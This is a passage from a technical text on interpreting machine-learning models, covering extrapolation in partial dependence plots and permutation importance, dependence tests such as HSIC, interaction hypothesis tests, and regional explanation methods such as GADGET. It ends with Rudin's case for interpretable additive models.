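The function $f$ does contain an interaction, so none of these scores is wrong about it. Molnar and colleagues note that extrapolation can be the right choice for testing how sensitive a model is outside the data. For example, an engineer worried about a broken sensor should know what the model predicts when the two temperatures disagree. But someone describing the model's behaviour on ordinary days should not report the interaction.

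Giles Hooker described these problems for PDPs in 2007, and he and Lucas Mentch later extended the warning to permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Some risk remains even when features are independent. Many software packages evaluate PDPs on an equally spaced grid, and for a skewed feature such as income, most of that grid may lie between the bulk of the data and a few outliers. Molnar and colleagues recommend quantiles or randomly chosen observed values instead.

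### What ALE and conditional methods compute instead

ALE avoids most of the extrapolation because it moves each observation only across a short interval around its own value. In the temperature example, every move starts from nearly equal temperatures, where the slope is 1, so the ALE curve is a straight line with slope 1. The summed ALE curves then reproduce the predictions exactly.

An M-plot, or marginal plot, instead averages the predictions for observations that have $x_1$ near $v$. It uses only observed data, but it includes the effects of everything that changes along with $x_1$. Days with a higher temperature also have a higher felt temperature, so the slope is 2. The table compares the three curves. Its last column is for a second model, $f = x_2$, which ignores $x_1$.

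| Curve of $x_1$ | Slope at −1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 | Slope if the model ignores $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| ALE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M-plot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The M-plot correctly describes how predictions differ between cold and hot days, but the last column shows that it poorly describes what the model does with $x_1$.

Permutation importance also has conditional versions. If the model in the example predicts hire perfectly, shuffling the temperature across all days raises the mean squared error by 1.73, and 1.07 of that comes from the squared term, which never matters on real days. A conditional version shuffles the temperature only among days with similar values of the other features. Molnar and colleagues describe one that shuffles within subgroups of the data. With ten equal intervals of felt temperature as the subgroups, the error rises by only about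 0.007.

That tiny number measures only how much the temperature adds for someone who already knows the felt temperature. The felt temperature gets the same score, so an analyst who reads conditional importance in the ordinary way would conclude that neither feature matters, even though the model uses nothing else. Retraining the model without one of the two features would also show no loss. Shuffling both features together, so that each pair of values stays intact, raises the error by 2.67 and creates no impossible days. Grouping works well when the features within a group depend strongly on each other and only weakly on the rest.

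Molnar and colleagues show how the importance measures differ, using a linear model whose data come from a known causal structure. They edited the coefficients so that the model used only two features, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Ordinary permutation importance was positive for exactly those two. Conditional importance was positive only for $x_3$, the one feature that the model used and that carried information the others lacked. A conditional version of SAGE, which divides a model's performance among the features by the Shapley rule, assigned credit to every feature, including those the model ignored. An auditor checking whether a model uses a protected attribute could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the measure.

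Conditional methods also need to sample realistic values of one feature given the others. Doing this well is difficult with many continuous features, and a poor sampler reintroduces the extrapolation.

### Why a correlation of zero is not enough

Before choosing among these methods, the analyst should find out whether the features depend on one another. Most people look at the Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relations. Suppose $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Then $x_1$ determines $x_2$, but their correlation is zero because $x_2$ falls as $x_1$ goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. Rank correlations, which detect any steadily rising or falling relation, are also zero here.

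The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) detects relations of any shape. It compares pairs of observations and checks whether pairs that are similar in one feature also tend to be similar in the other. Let $k$ be the similarity of two random observations in $x_1$ and $l$ their similarity in $x_2$. Write $\bar k$ for the average similarity of one observation to all the others in $x_1$, and $\bar l$ for the same in $x_2$. Then

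$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k\,l] + \mathbb{E}[k]\,\mathbb{E}[l] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\bar k\,\bar l].$$

For the three-valued feature, we can set the similarity to 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. Two random observations have the same $x_1$ with probability 1/3 and the same $x_2$ with probability 5/9. If the features were independent, both would match with probability 5/27. But equal values of $x_1$ guarantee equal values of $x_2$, so both match with probability 1/3, or 9/27. The HSIC is $9/27 + 5/27 - 10/27 = 4/27$, whereas under independence it would be zero. For continuous features, analysts usually measure similarity with a bell-shaped function of the distance between two values. They can check whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce by shuffling one feature many times and recomputing the HSIC each time.

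Molnar and colleagues show a scatter plot of two highly dependent features with a correlation near zero. A test based on the Pearson correlation is not significant, while an HSIC test rejects independence. They recommend using at least one measure that can detect nonlinear dependence, such as HSIC, alongside the correlation.

Pairwise checks can miss dependence among three or more features. Suppose two features are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a third is their product. Every pair is independent, so even HSIC is zero for each pair, but half of the eight possible combinations never occur. Flipping the sign of any one feature while keeping the others fixed always produces one of the missing combinations. To detect this dependence, the analyst can compute HSIC between one feature and all the others together, or train a flexible model to predict each feature from the rest.

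### Rescaling the curves as a test

Selbæk and Hammer propose a check that avoids modelling the features at all. When the features are independent, the summed PDPs are the best additive summary of the model, so multiplying each curve by a fitted number cannot improve it. If it does improve the score on new data, dependence is a likely reason. The refitting gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{R^2_{\text{rescaled}} - R^2_{\text{original}}}{R^2_{\text{original}}}.$$

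The analyst fits the multipliers by least squares on the training data and computes both scores on held-out data. In the temperature example, rescaling raises the PDPs' score from 0.73 to 0.79.

To test the idea, Selbæk and Hammer generated data with eight normally distributed features and the same correlation between every pair. The table gives the gain for PDPs in per cent. The column for independent features covers five designs, from no interactions to interactions that make up three quarters of the variance.

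| Model | Independent | Correlation 0.30 | Correlation 0.60 | Correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | −0.1 to 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.3 to 0.3 | 2.4 | 18.0 | 59.0 |
| Random forest | −4.1 to −1.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Support vector machine | −0.4 to 0.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 38.0 |

When the features are independent, the gain is close to zero for three of the four kinds of model, however strong the interactions are. It is negative for the fourth kind, random forests, so an analyst has to know the usual value for the kind of model before calling a gain high. The size of the gain also does not measure how dependent the features are, since the same data give 3.9 per cent for one model and 59 per cent for another.

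Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the difference comes from how the models extrapolate. A tree ensemble can only return averages of values from the training data, so its predictions for impossible inputs stay within a sensible range. Neural networks and support vector machines are smooth functions that can give extreme predictions where there is no data, which distorts the height of their PDPs. At a correlation of 0.85, the original PDPs scored 0.89 and 0.91 for the two tree ensembles, 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer did not test their explanation by comparing predictions on and off the data, but it would fit the one catastrophic PDP failure in their study, a support vector machine that led them to drop a data set.

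They also write that leaving the curves unscaled loses only 1 to 2 per cent at the correlations typical of real tables. Their own results contradict this, since the rise from 0.702 to 0.805 on the real data sets is a gain of about 15 per cent. A few smooth models may account for much of that gain, but an analyst should not assume the loss is small.

A high gain can have other causes, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge. Rescaling helps any method that gets the height of its curves wrong, such as LIME. A low gain is even less informative. In one harmless case, the model is additive, so its PDPs are exactly right however dependent the features are, and the gain is zero.

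Take $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Both PDPs are flat because each feature averages to zero, so the summed PDPs score 0. Multiplying flat curves by any number leaves them flat, so the gain in score is also zero. Yet when $\rho$ is high, the two features are nearly equal, and $x_1x_2$ is close to $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, which is additive. The best additive summary scores

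$$R^2 = \frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2},$$

which is 0.97 at a correlation of 0.85.

ALE recovers most of this. The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among observations with the same $x_1$, and adding up these slopes gives the parabola $\rho x_1^2/2$. The two ALE curves together score 0.96, as do the curves drawn through the SHAP values. In this way, an explanation can score higher than the additive share computed from PDPs, as 48 per cent of the scores for ALE, SHAP and LIME did on Selbæk and Hammer's real data. A low additive share therefore does not prove that interactions matter on the data, unless the features are close to independent.

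The example also shows why some people find ALE curves confusing. The curve for $x_1$ is a parabola because observations with a high $x_1$ also have a high $x_2$, which makes the slope steeper. The shape does not imply that the model contains $x_1^2$. The curve is accurate for small changes near the data, but it does not show what happens if $x_1$ rises from −2 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 1.

### Noise in the check, in the model and in the fit

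So far we have assumed a fixed model and unlimited observations. With limited data, a curve or score can mislead because the check uses a small sample, a different training sample would have produced a different model, or the model fits the real world poorly.

Molnar and colleagues use a simulation to separate the variation in a partial dependence plot (PDP) that comes from the sample used to draw it from the variation that comes from retraining the model on new data. The outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature, $x_1$, has no effect. They trained a random forest on 100 observations and drew the PDP of $x_1$. They drew ten more PDPs of the same forest, each from a new sample of 100 observations, and then trained ten new forests, each on a new training sample. A single PDP shows neither kind of variation, so any slope in it looks like an effect.

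If the model is additive in the feature, its PDP is a fixed shape plus the average of everything else, so a new sample only moves the whole curve up or down. For the true function in this simulation, the typical shift with 100 observations is 0.09, and centring the curve removes it. A new sample changes the curve's shape only if the feature interacts with others. Retraining the forest can change the shape even when there are no interactions.

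The variation that matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A bank that has to explain the model it uses only needs to consider variation from the sample used in the check. A researcher who wants to know whether $x_1$ affects the outcome has to retrain the model, because a slope that appears in one forest but not the next is a property of the individual forests. The white-wine models, which gave conflicting results for pH, show the same problem.

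If a model is wrong in the same way every time it is trained, retraining does not reveal the problem. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the outcome is $x_1^2 + x_2 - 5x_1x_2$ plus noise, and a third feature has no effect. A linear regression had high error on both training and test data. A random forest had low training error but much higher test error, and its PDPs were ragged, especially near the ends of each feature's range. A support vector machine had low error on both, and its PDPs came closest to the true curves.

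The linear regression would score perfectly on every check of its explanations. Its additive share is 1, its H-statistics are 0, its MEC is 1 and its ICE curves are parallel. But the true relation has both a curve and a strong interaction, and only the model's prediction error shows that it misses them.

A model can be accurate and stable without describing causes. Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data with five features. Two caused the outcome, and the other three only helped to predict it. The regression explained 94 per cent of the variance and gave all five features coefficients of about the same size, 0.32 to 0.34 in absolute value. More data would only make the coefficients of the three non-causal features more precise.

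### Bootstrap intervals for ALE curves

The bootstrap is the usual way to put a confidence interval around a curve whose distribution is unknown. It draws many samples of the original size from the data, with replacement, recomputes the curve on each, and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 95 per cent of the results. ALE divides the feature into bins at its quantiles, which change from sample to sample, so the software has to fix the bins on the full data set before it can combine the curves.

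Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, compares two versions of the bootstrap. The data-only version resamples the observations but keeps the same model. The other version also retrains the model on every sample, which takes far longer. For a random forest that predicts diamond prices from a large data set, Okoli used the data-only version with 100 samples and got almost the same curves as without the bootstrap. For a generalised additive model of average mathematics scores at only 160 schools, the data-only intervals were narrow for nearly every feature. Retraining made them much wider, and most of the apparent effects could no longer be distinguished from those of random features, except at the extremes of some features.

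Okoli also added a feature of pure random numbers to the schools data. In the retrained model, its average effect on the mathematics score was 0.36 points, nearly as large as the 0.38 points for whether a school was public or Catholic. The 95 per cent interval for the random feature's average effect ran from 0.11 to 0.58. An interval above zero is not evidence of an effect here, because the measure averages absolute values and so is positive for any curve that isn't perfectly flat.

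A better comparison is with the effects of many random features, which is the purpose of Okoli's p-values. They do not solve the problem here, since the p-value for the random feature's average effect is 0.000. This is not a typical case, however, because Okoli chose the random seed for its interesting results. Okoli also uses a practical cutoff of 5 on a scale of outcome percentiles. The random feature scored 4.8 and the type of school 5.0, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

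Bootstrap intervals measure only how much a curve varies. If every retrained model extrapolates in the same direction, a PDP can have a narrow interval around a misleading curve.

### A hypothesis test for interactions

Intervals around curves do not test whether a feature interacts with others. Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, propose a test that works with any model and does not require retraining. For a chosen set of features $s$, it compares $f$ with a version that has no interactions involving $s$:

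$$g(x) = \mathrm{PD}_{-s}(x_{-s}) + \sum_{j\in s}\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{PD}_{-s}$ is the joint partial dependence on all the features outside $s$. The test checks whether $f$ and $g$ have the same variance. Since

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) - \mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{Cov}(f+g,\; f-g),$$

the difference in variance is an average over observations. For each test observation, the method takes $f+g$ and $f-g$, subtracts their means and multiplies the results to get $q_i$. The test statistic is $z = \sqrt{n}\,\bar q/\mathrm{sd}(q)$, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

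In the three-feature example with $s = \{x_2\}$, the function $g$ is $3x_1$. The variances are 15 and 3, so $q$ has an average of 12, and its standard deviation is about 16. With 100 test observations, $z$ is typically about 7.5, which is clear evidence of the interaction.

Dependent features can mislead this test too. In the temperature example, the variance on the data is 1.33 for $f$ and 1.69 for $g$, a difference of −0.36, although $g$ can never vary more than $f$ when the features are independent. Given enough data, the test will report an interaction that doesn't affect any observed day.

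In Welchowski and Edelmann's simulations with five features and linear models, the test needed at most 200 observations to reach a power of about 0.8 when correlations were low. At that power, it finds a real interaction in about 80 per cent of runs. Higher correlations reduced the power. A single interaction was harder to find among many features. With 1,000 observations and about 30 features, at least a quarter of the runs gave a statistic of zero or below. With random forests on simulated credit data, the test needed several hundred observations to reach a power of 0.8.

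The rate of false alarms was close to the intended 5 per cent in nearly all of these simulations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models fitted in the runs without a true interaction could not learn a false one. They were either linear models without the tested interactions or forests of trees with a single split, and they had the same form as the process that generated the data. For such models, $f$ and $g$ differ only by a constant, so in exact arithmetic the statistic is zero divided by zero, and its computed value depends on rounding errors. The R package documentation (Welchowski, *testIAD mpfr*) warns that numerical precision affects the rate of false alarms for this reason.

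Analysts worry that a flexible model may have learned a small interaction from noise. The mathematical guarantee covers this case only if such false interactions shrink fast enough as the training data grow, which usually requires a training set much larger than the test set. The simulations used training and test sets of the same size.

A second version of the test deals with this case more directly by checking whether $f$ predicts the observed outcomes better than $g$ does. An interaction learned from noise should not improve those predictions. Welchowski and Edelmann tried this version with a spline model that could learn any pairwise interaction. The false alarm rate stayed slightly below 5 per cent, and 100 observations were enough for a power above 0.8. However, the features explained 95 per cent of the variance in the outcome, which rarely happens with real data. Welchowski and Edelmann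 also note that theory does not guarantee the false alarm rate for this version.

For questions about the world, the second version is the better choice. For questions about a particular model, an analyst needs neither.

### Testing many pairs

A single test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Molnar and colleagues calculate that testing 50 irrelevant features gives at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs to test for interactions, and an analyst should expect 9 or 10 significant results even if no pair interacts.

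The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 190 pairs, the level becomes 0.00026, and $z$ must exceed about 3.65 instead of 1.96. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5 per cent but makes real interactions harder to find. To detect one with a power of 0.8, the analyst needs about 2.6 times as many observations as for a single test. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

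Molnar and colleagues show how correcting for multiple tests affects permutation importance. They trained random forests on data with two relevant features and up to 998 irrelevant ones, and tested the importance of every feature. The tests found the two relevant features every time. As they added irrelevant features, the number that appeared important grew considerably without a correction, but only modestly with the Bonferroni correction. They note that users of such tests often make no correction.

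Analysts who use a test only to decide which pairs to plot can tolerate some false alarms, since each one leads to just one unnecessary plot. They can control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. At a rate of 10 per cent, about one in ten of the plotted pairs would be there by chance.

Ranking the pairs first doesn't avoid the problem. If an analyst scores all 190 pairs and tests only the five highest on the same data, those five are the most likely to look significant by chance, so dividing the significance level by five is not enough. The analyst should either correct for all 190 pairs or test the five on data not used to train the model or choose the pairs.

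## Explaining a model when interactions are strong

When an explanation fails its checks because of interactions that affect real predictions, redrawing the one-feature curves will not fix it. The analyst can instead split the data into regions where such curves are accurate, show the interaction itself, or replace the model with a simpler one.

Splitting works perfectly in the three-feature example because the model is additive on each side of $x_3 = 0$, so two sets of curves describe it completely. With a real model, nobody knows where the boundary lies, or whether there is one, so an algorithm has to look for it.

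### How GADGET finds regions

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), which grows a decision tree. The tree groups observations for which the features have similar effects, rather than observations with similar outcomes as an ordinary regression tree does.

The algorithm starts from local effects, meaning the effect of one feature on the prediction for one observation. For PDPs, these are the ICE curves, each shifted to average zero. The shift removes all terms that do not involve the feature, such as $3x_1$ from the curves of $x_2$. For ALE, the local effects are the changes in prediction across the short intervals, and for SHAP they are the SHAP values.

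Next, the algorithm measures how much the local effects differ. Write $h_j^{(i)}(v)$ for the local effect of feature $j$ on observation $i$ at the value $v$, and $\bar h_j(v)$ for its average over the observations in a region $A$. The spread of feature $j$ in that region is

$$R_j(A) = \sum_{v \in A}\;\sum_{i \in A}\left(h_j^{(i)}(v) - \bar h_j(v)\right)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the grid values of feature $j$ that lie in the region. The main effect of $j$ is the same for every observation, so subtracting the average cancels it, and only interactions contribute to the spread.

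To choose a split, the algorithm tries every permitted feature and split point. For each candidate, it adds up the spread that would remain in the two parts for all the features whose effects the user wants to explain. It then takes the split with the smallest total. The table shows some candidates for the three-feature example, with each sum divided by the number of observations and grid values in the full data. It omits $x_1$, whose spread is always zero.

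| Split | Spread of $x_2$ | Spread of $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| $x_3$ at 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| $x_2$ at 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $x_3$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting $x_2$ at zero removes about four fifths of the spread without separating the two slopes. Part of this reduction occurs only because the algorithm now compares each observation with the others over half the range of $x_2$. Splitting $x_3$ at zero is still better because it removes all of the spread.

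After that split, the PDP of $x_2$ has a slope of −6 in one region and +6 in the other, and every ICE curve follows its region's line. The PDP of $x_3$ is flat in both regions because the jump lies exactly on the boundary. Anyone who reports these curves therefore has to present the split itself as the effect of $x_3$.

GADGET's developers tested it on a similar function, in which the slope of $x_1$ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of $x_3$, and $x_3$ also has a main effect with slope 1. They trained a small neural network on 500 noisy observations. GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$ and removed 99 per cent of the spread. The regional curves for $x_1$ had slopes of −2.9 and 2.93, close to the true values.

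The SHAP and ALE versions need more care. SHAP gives each feature half of a two-way interaction, so the regional slopes of $x_2$ in the three-feature example would be −3 and 3 unless the software recomputes the SHAP values inside each region. With ALE, a neural network causes trouble because it learns a steep slope where the true function jumps, so its prediction changes are erratic near the boundary. If these changes vary at least twice as much as those in the rest of the region, GADGET replaces them with random draws that match the rest. This prevents unnecessary splits, but it also makes the reported spread near the boundary smaller than the model's actual spread.

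### When to stop splitting

If GADGET is allowed to split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest, enough splits will remove all the spread, but they may leave too many regions to interpret. To keep the number of regions down, the user can limit the depth of the tree, set a minimum number of observations per region, and require each split to remove at least $\gamma$ times as much spread as the split before it. GADGET's developers recommend a maximum depth between 3 and 6 and a $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.25.

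These settings matter most for smooth interactions. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, with both features uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and only the effect of $x_1$ is of interest. Its slope is $x_2$, which changes continuously, so there is no natural place to split. Splitting $x_2$ at zero removes 75 per cent of the spread. Splitting one of the halves removes another 9.4 per cent of the original spread, which is 0.125 times as much as the first split removed. Every later split has this same ratio to the split above it. The tree therefore stops at two regions with $\gamma = 0.2$, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ it grows until it reaches the depth limit or runs out of observations, and both values are within the recommended range. A two-feature surface would describe this model better than any number of regions.

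Every additional split candidate also gives the algorithm another chance to split on noise. GADGET's developers therefore propose selecting the interacting features beforehand with a procedure called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). PINT shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and computes each feature's spread, repeating this 100 or 200 times. Shuffling destroys every relation between features and outcome but keeps the relations among the features, so any spread in the retrained models comes from noise. A feature counts as interacting if its spread in the original model is above the 95th percentile of the spreads from the retrained models.

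In simulations with 500 observations and 1,000 repetitions, PINT flagged each feature about 5 per cent of the time when the outcome was pure noise. As the developers strengthened an interaction between two features, PINT came to flag both almost every time, and false alarms for the other two features fell to zero.

PINT fails in a constructed example where the outcome depends on $x_1\exp(x_2)$ and a third feature, $x_3$, is almost a copy of $\exp(x_2)$. A support vector machine can learn $x_1x_3$ more easily than the true formula, and PINT then flags $x_3$ too often. These flags are wrong about the data but probably right about the model, which may well use $x_3$.

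Selecting features this way helped GADGET only modestly. In one test, two features interacted, and a third was closely correlated with one of them but had only a main effect. All three versions of GADGET split on the third feature in at least some runs without PINT, but never did with it. For the PDP version with 300 observations, PINT reduced the median number of regions from four to three, and the regions removed slightly less of the spread.

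### Unstable splits and small regions

A split found in one data set may not appear in another. GADGET's developers repeated the experiment with slopes of 3 and −3 on 30 data sets of 1,000 observations, at four levels of correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version split on $x_3$ every time. At 0.9, with a neural network, the PDP version chose the wrong feature for its first split in nine of the 30 runs. The SHAP version did so once, but it made an unnecessary second split in seven runs. The ALE version made neither mistake. Extrapolation probably caused the PDP version's errors.

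ALE did worse in another test, where the slope of $x_1$ took one of five values depending on four other features. The correct tree therefore had five regions. The table shows how many regions each version found in 30 runs with 1,000 observations.

| Version | Boosting: median (range) | Random forest: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 5 (2 to 7) | 5 (2 to 11) |
| ALE | 7 (3 to 15) | 9 (3 to 16) |
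| SHAP, recomputed in each region | 5 (2 to 8) | 5 (3 to 12) |
| SHAP, not recomputed | 2 (2 to 7) | 2 (2 to 11) |

SHAP without recomputation usually stopped after one split because the remaining interactions involved three or four features, and SHAP gives each feature only a third or a quarter of each such interaction. Splitting the data into 16 regions, by contrast, leaves an average of about 62 observations in each, and the minimum in this test was 40. With ten ALE intervals, a region of 40 observations has four per interval. Adding unlabelled records can make the curves less noisy, but the model may have learned its behaviour in that region from equally few cases.

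The boundaries are similarly uncertain in real applications. GADGET's developers trained a support vector machine to predict whether the COMPAS score rates a defendant as high-risk, using records of 3,373 people. The PDP version split on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes, which removed 86 per cent of the spread. On average, the model's predictions differed only slightly by ethnicity and gender. The differences were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few, which an auditor would want to know. But the PDP version split prior crimes at 4.5 and the SHAP version at 2.5, and both reduced the spread by practically the same amount. The method therefore determines which region someone with three or four prior crimes falls in, so neither number is a threshold that the model uses.

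For hourly bicycle hire, PINT selected only the hour and whether the day was a working day. One split on working days removed 88 per cent of the spread of the hour effect. Predicted hire peaks in the rush hours and dips around noon on working days, and the pattern is reversed on other days. PINT had rejected temperature, but a further split on it reduced the spread by another 15 per cent, which shows that selecting features beforehand can exclude a useful split.

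The hardest case was a random forest that detects spam from 57 features. Dropping features with almost no spread cut the number to 30, and PINT cut it to 12. GADGET then found five regions, which removed 67 per cent of the spread in those 12 features. Because a third of the spread remained, individual emails can still deviate considerably from the curves for their region.

Before relying on a region, an analyst should regrow the tree on resampled data and check whether the same split appears. It also helps to compute the fidelity score inside each region, using observations that were not used to find it.

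### Forerunners and a rival

*VINE* (visual interaction effects; Britton, 2019) describes regional explanations as exceptions to a global one. For example, warm weather raises bicycle hire in general but may make little difference in heavy rain. VINE finds such exceptions by clustering ICE curves with similar slopes, a step that Goldstein and colleagues had left for later research. It then describes each cluster with a single split on one feature and merges clusters whose descriptions are nearly the same.

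In the three-feature example, two clusters would separate the rising curves of $x_2$ from the falling ones, and the sign of $x_3$ would describe each cluster. But the user has to choose the number of clusters, and a poor choice can give poor clusters. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on a function in which $x_2$ has a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$. With two clusters, VINE correctly divided the curves by $x_3$. With five, it merged the clusters into three, two of which still contained curves with clearly different shapes. Britton reports that VINE's plots gave more accurate predictions than PDPs on several data sets, but several curves per feature should usually predict better than one.

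REPID avoids this problem by searching for groups and their descriptions at the same time. It is the direct predecessor of GADGET and is equivalent to GADGET's PDP version with one feature of interest and all other features as split candidates. If the forest had learned the function above exactly, splitting on $x_3$ would remove 80 per cent of the spread of $x_2$, and splitting both halves on $x_1$ would remove the rest.

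REPID's drawback is that it gives each feature its own regions, so explaining 20 features may take 20 trees. It can also miss higher-order interactions that GADGET finds. In the three-sign model $s_1s_2s_3$, the slope of $s_3$ is $s_1s_2$. Splitting on $s_1$ alone leaves rising and falling curves in both halves, so the split brings no improvement and REPID stops. The same split does improve GADGET's objective when all three features are of interest, because fixing $s_1$ removes the spread in $s_1$'s own curves. A second split, on $s_2$ or $s_3$, then removes the remaining spread.

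Amoukou and Brunel group observations by the importance of their features instead of the shape of the effects. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and then one model for each feature, with that feature left out. For every observation, it measures a feature's importance by how much the prediction worsens without that feature. It then clusters observations with similar importances and explains each observation with its cluster's average importances.

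They tested this on functions that use different features in different regions, such as $x_1 + x_2$ if $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. The table shows how often the top-ranked features were ones the function used for a given observation, averaged over 50 runs. They left out the features that define the regions.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
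|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One ranking for all observations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The clustering causes the gap between the first two rows. For the pieces with interactions, varying the number of clusters from 2 to 20 never raised the score above 0.64, so the main difficulty is finding the regions. Clusters that mix regions also mix their importances, in proportion to the number of misplaced observations.

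The reported SHAP result for linear pieces is hard to reconcile with the formula. When $x_6$ is negative, the exact SHAP value is $0.75x_1$ for a feature the model uses and $0.25x_3$ for one it does not. Amoukou and Brunel correctly object that SHAP credits the unused feature, but if features were ranked by these values, about 80 per cent of those in the top two places would still be correct, twice the reported rate.

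R-LOCO fails on the interaction in the three-feature example. Leaving out $x_2$ or $x_3$ gives the same squared error, $36x_2^2$, on both sides of $x_3 = 0$, so the clustering cannot separate the two sides. Amoukou and Brunel describe this failure for a function of the same form and suggest adding the signed change in the prediction. This does not help if $x_2$ takes both signs, because an observation with $x_2 = 0.5$ and a positive $x_3$ has a signed change of 3 for both features, and so does one with $x_2 = -0.5$ and a negative $x_3$. GADGET separates these cases with one split. R-LOCO finds where a feature matters, whereas GADGET finds where its effect changes shape, and none of the experiments described here compares the two methods directly.

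### Showing a two-way effect next to the main effects

If only one or two pairs of features interact strongly, it is simpler to plot those pairs jointly and keep the one-feature curves for the other features. In the three-feature example, that means a line for $x_1$ and a surface for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Since only the sign of $x_3$ matters, two lines for $x_2$, one for each sign, contain the same information as the surface and are easier to read than a heat map.

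The analyst also has to decide whether to plot the pure interaction or the joint effect, which includes both main effects. In the model with two equally common risk factors and log-odds of $-4 + 2a + 2b$, the average prediction on the probability scale is 0.19. Each factor has a main effect of +0.12 when present and −0.12 when absent, and the interaction is +0.07 when the factors agree and −0.07 when they differ. These terms sum to the model's predictions, but a reader could easily take the +0.07 for a patient with neither factor as a sign of raised risk. The predictions themselves are clearer, at 0.02 with neither factor, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both.

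The joint effect is better for readers, and the centred terms are better for calculating how much variance each part contributes. A report that includes both should label each one clearly, because adding a joint surface to the two main-effect curves counts the main effects twice. It should never show a main-effect curve for a strongly interacting feature without also showing the feature it interacts with.

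Regional curves still average over differences between observations. GADGET's PDP plots show how much the effects on individual observations differ as a band of 1.96 standard deviations around each curve. The band looks like a confidence interval but isn't one, so collecting more data will not make it narrower.

### Fitting a simpler model instead

An analyst who needs only main effects and a few pairs can also fit a model that contains nothing else. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed such models in 2013 under the name GA2M, for generalized additive models with pairwise interactions:

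$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y]\big) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in K} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Here $g$ is a fixed scale such as log-odds, and $K$ is a short list of pairs. The procedure first fits the main effects. It then scores every pair by how well a crude surface predicts the error left by the main effects, adds the best pairs, and fits their surfaces properly.

In the three-feature example, the main effects miss $\pm 6x_2$. Cutting $x_2$ and $x_3$ at zero gives four cells with averages of 3 or −3, which explain 75 per cent of the missing variance. The pairs that include $x_1$ explain none, so the procedure picks the right pair. The fitted terms are the whole model, so the explanation residual is zero. The procedure would find nothing in the three-sign model, and like any model, it can divide an interaction arbitrarily between correlated features.

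The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she points out that an explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases. She also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate on structured data with meaningful features. Many different models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that a simple one is among them.

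The first part of the argument is strong whenever people will accept only a simple explanation. As Selbæk and Hammer concluded, explaining a complex model additively discards the same kind of information as fitting an additive model, and the fitted additive model has the advantage of being the one that produces the decisions. The second part is empirical, and an analyst can test it by fitting both models to the data and comparing their errors.

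Published comparisons on tabular data suggest that additive models often, but not always, lose little accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On the 13 data sets that Selbæk and Hammer used in 2026, even a plain linear model had an average AUC only 0.034 below that of the complex models. A good additive model should lose less, since curves and selected pairwise interactions should recover some of that gap.

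The white wine data set is a counterexample. In the search by Molnar and colleagues, allowing only weak interactions raised the average error by about a quarter, and allowing only straight-line effects without interactions raised it by about two fifths. Averaging results over many data sets would hide a case like this.

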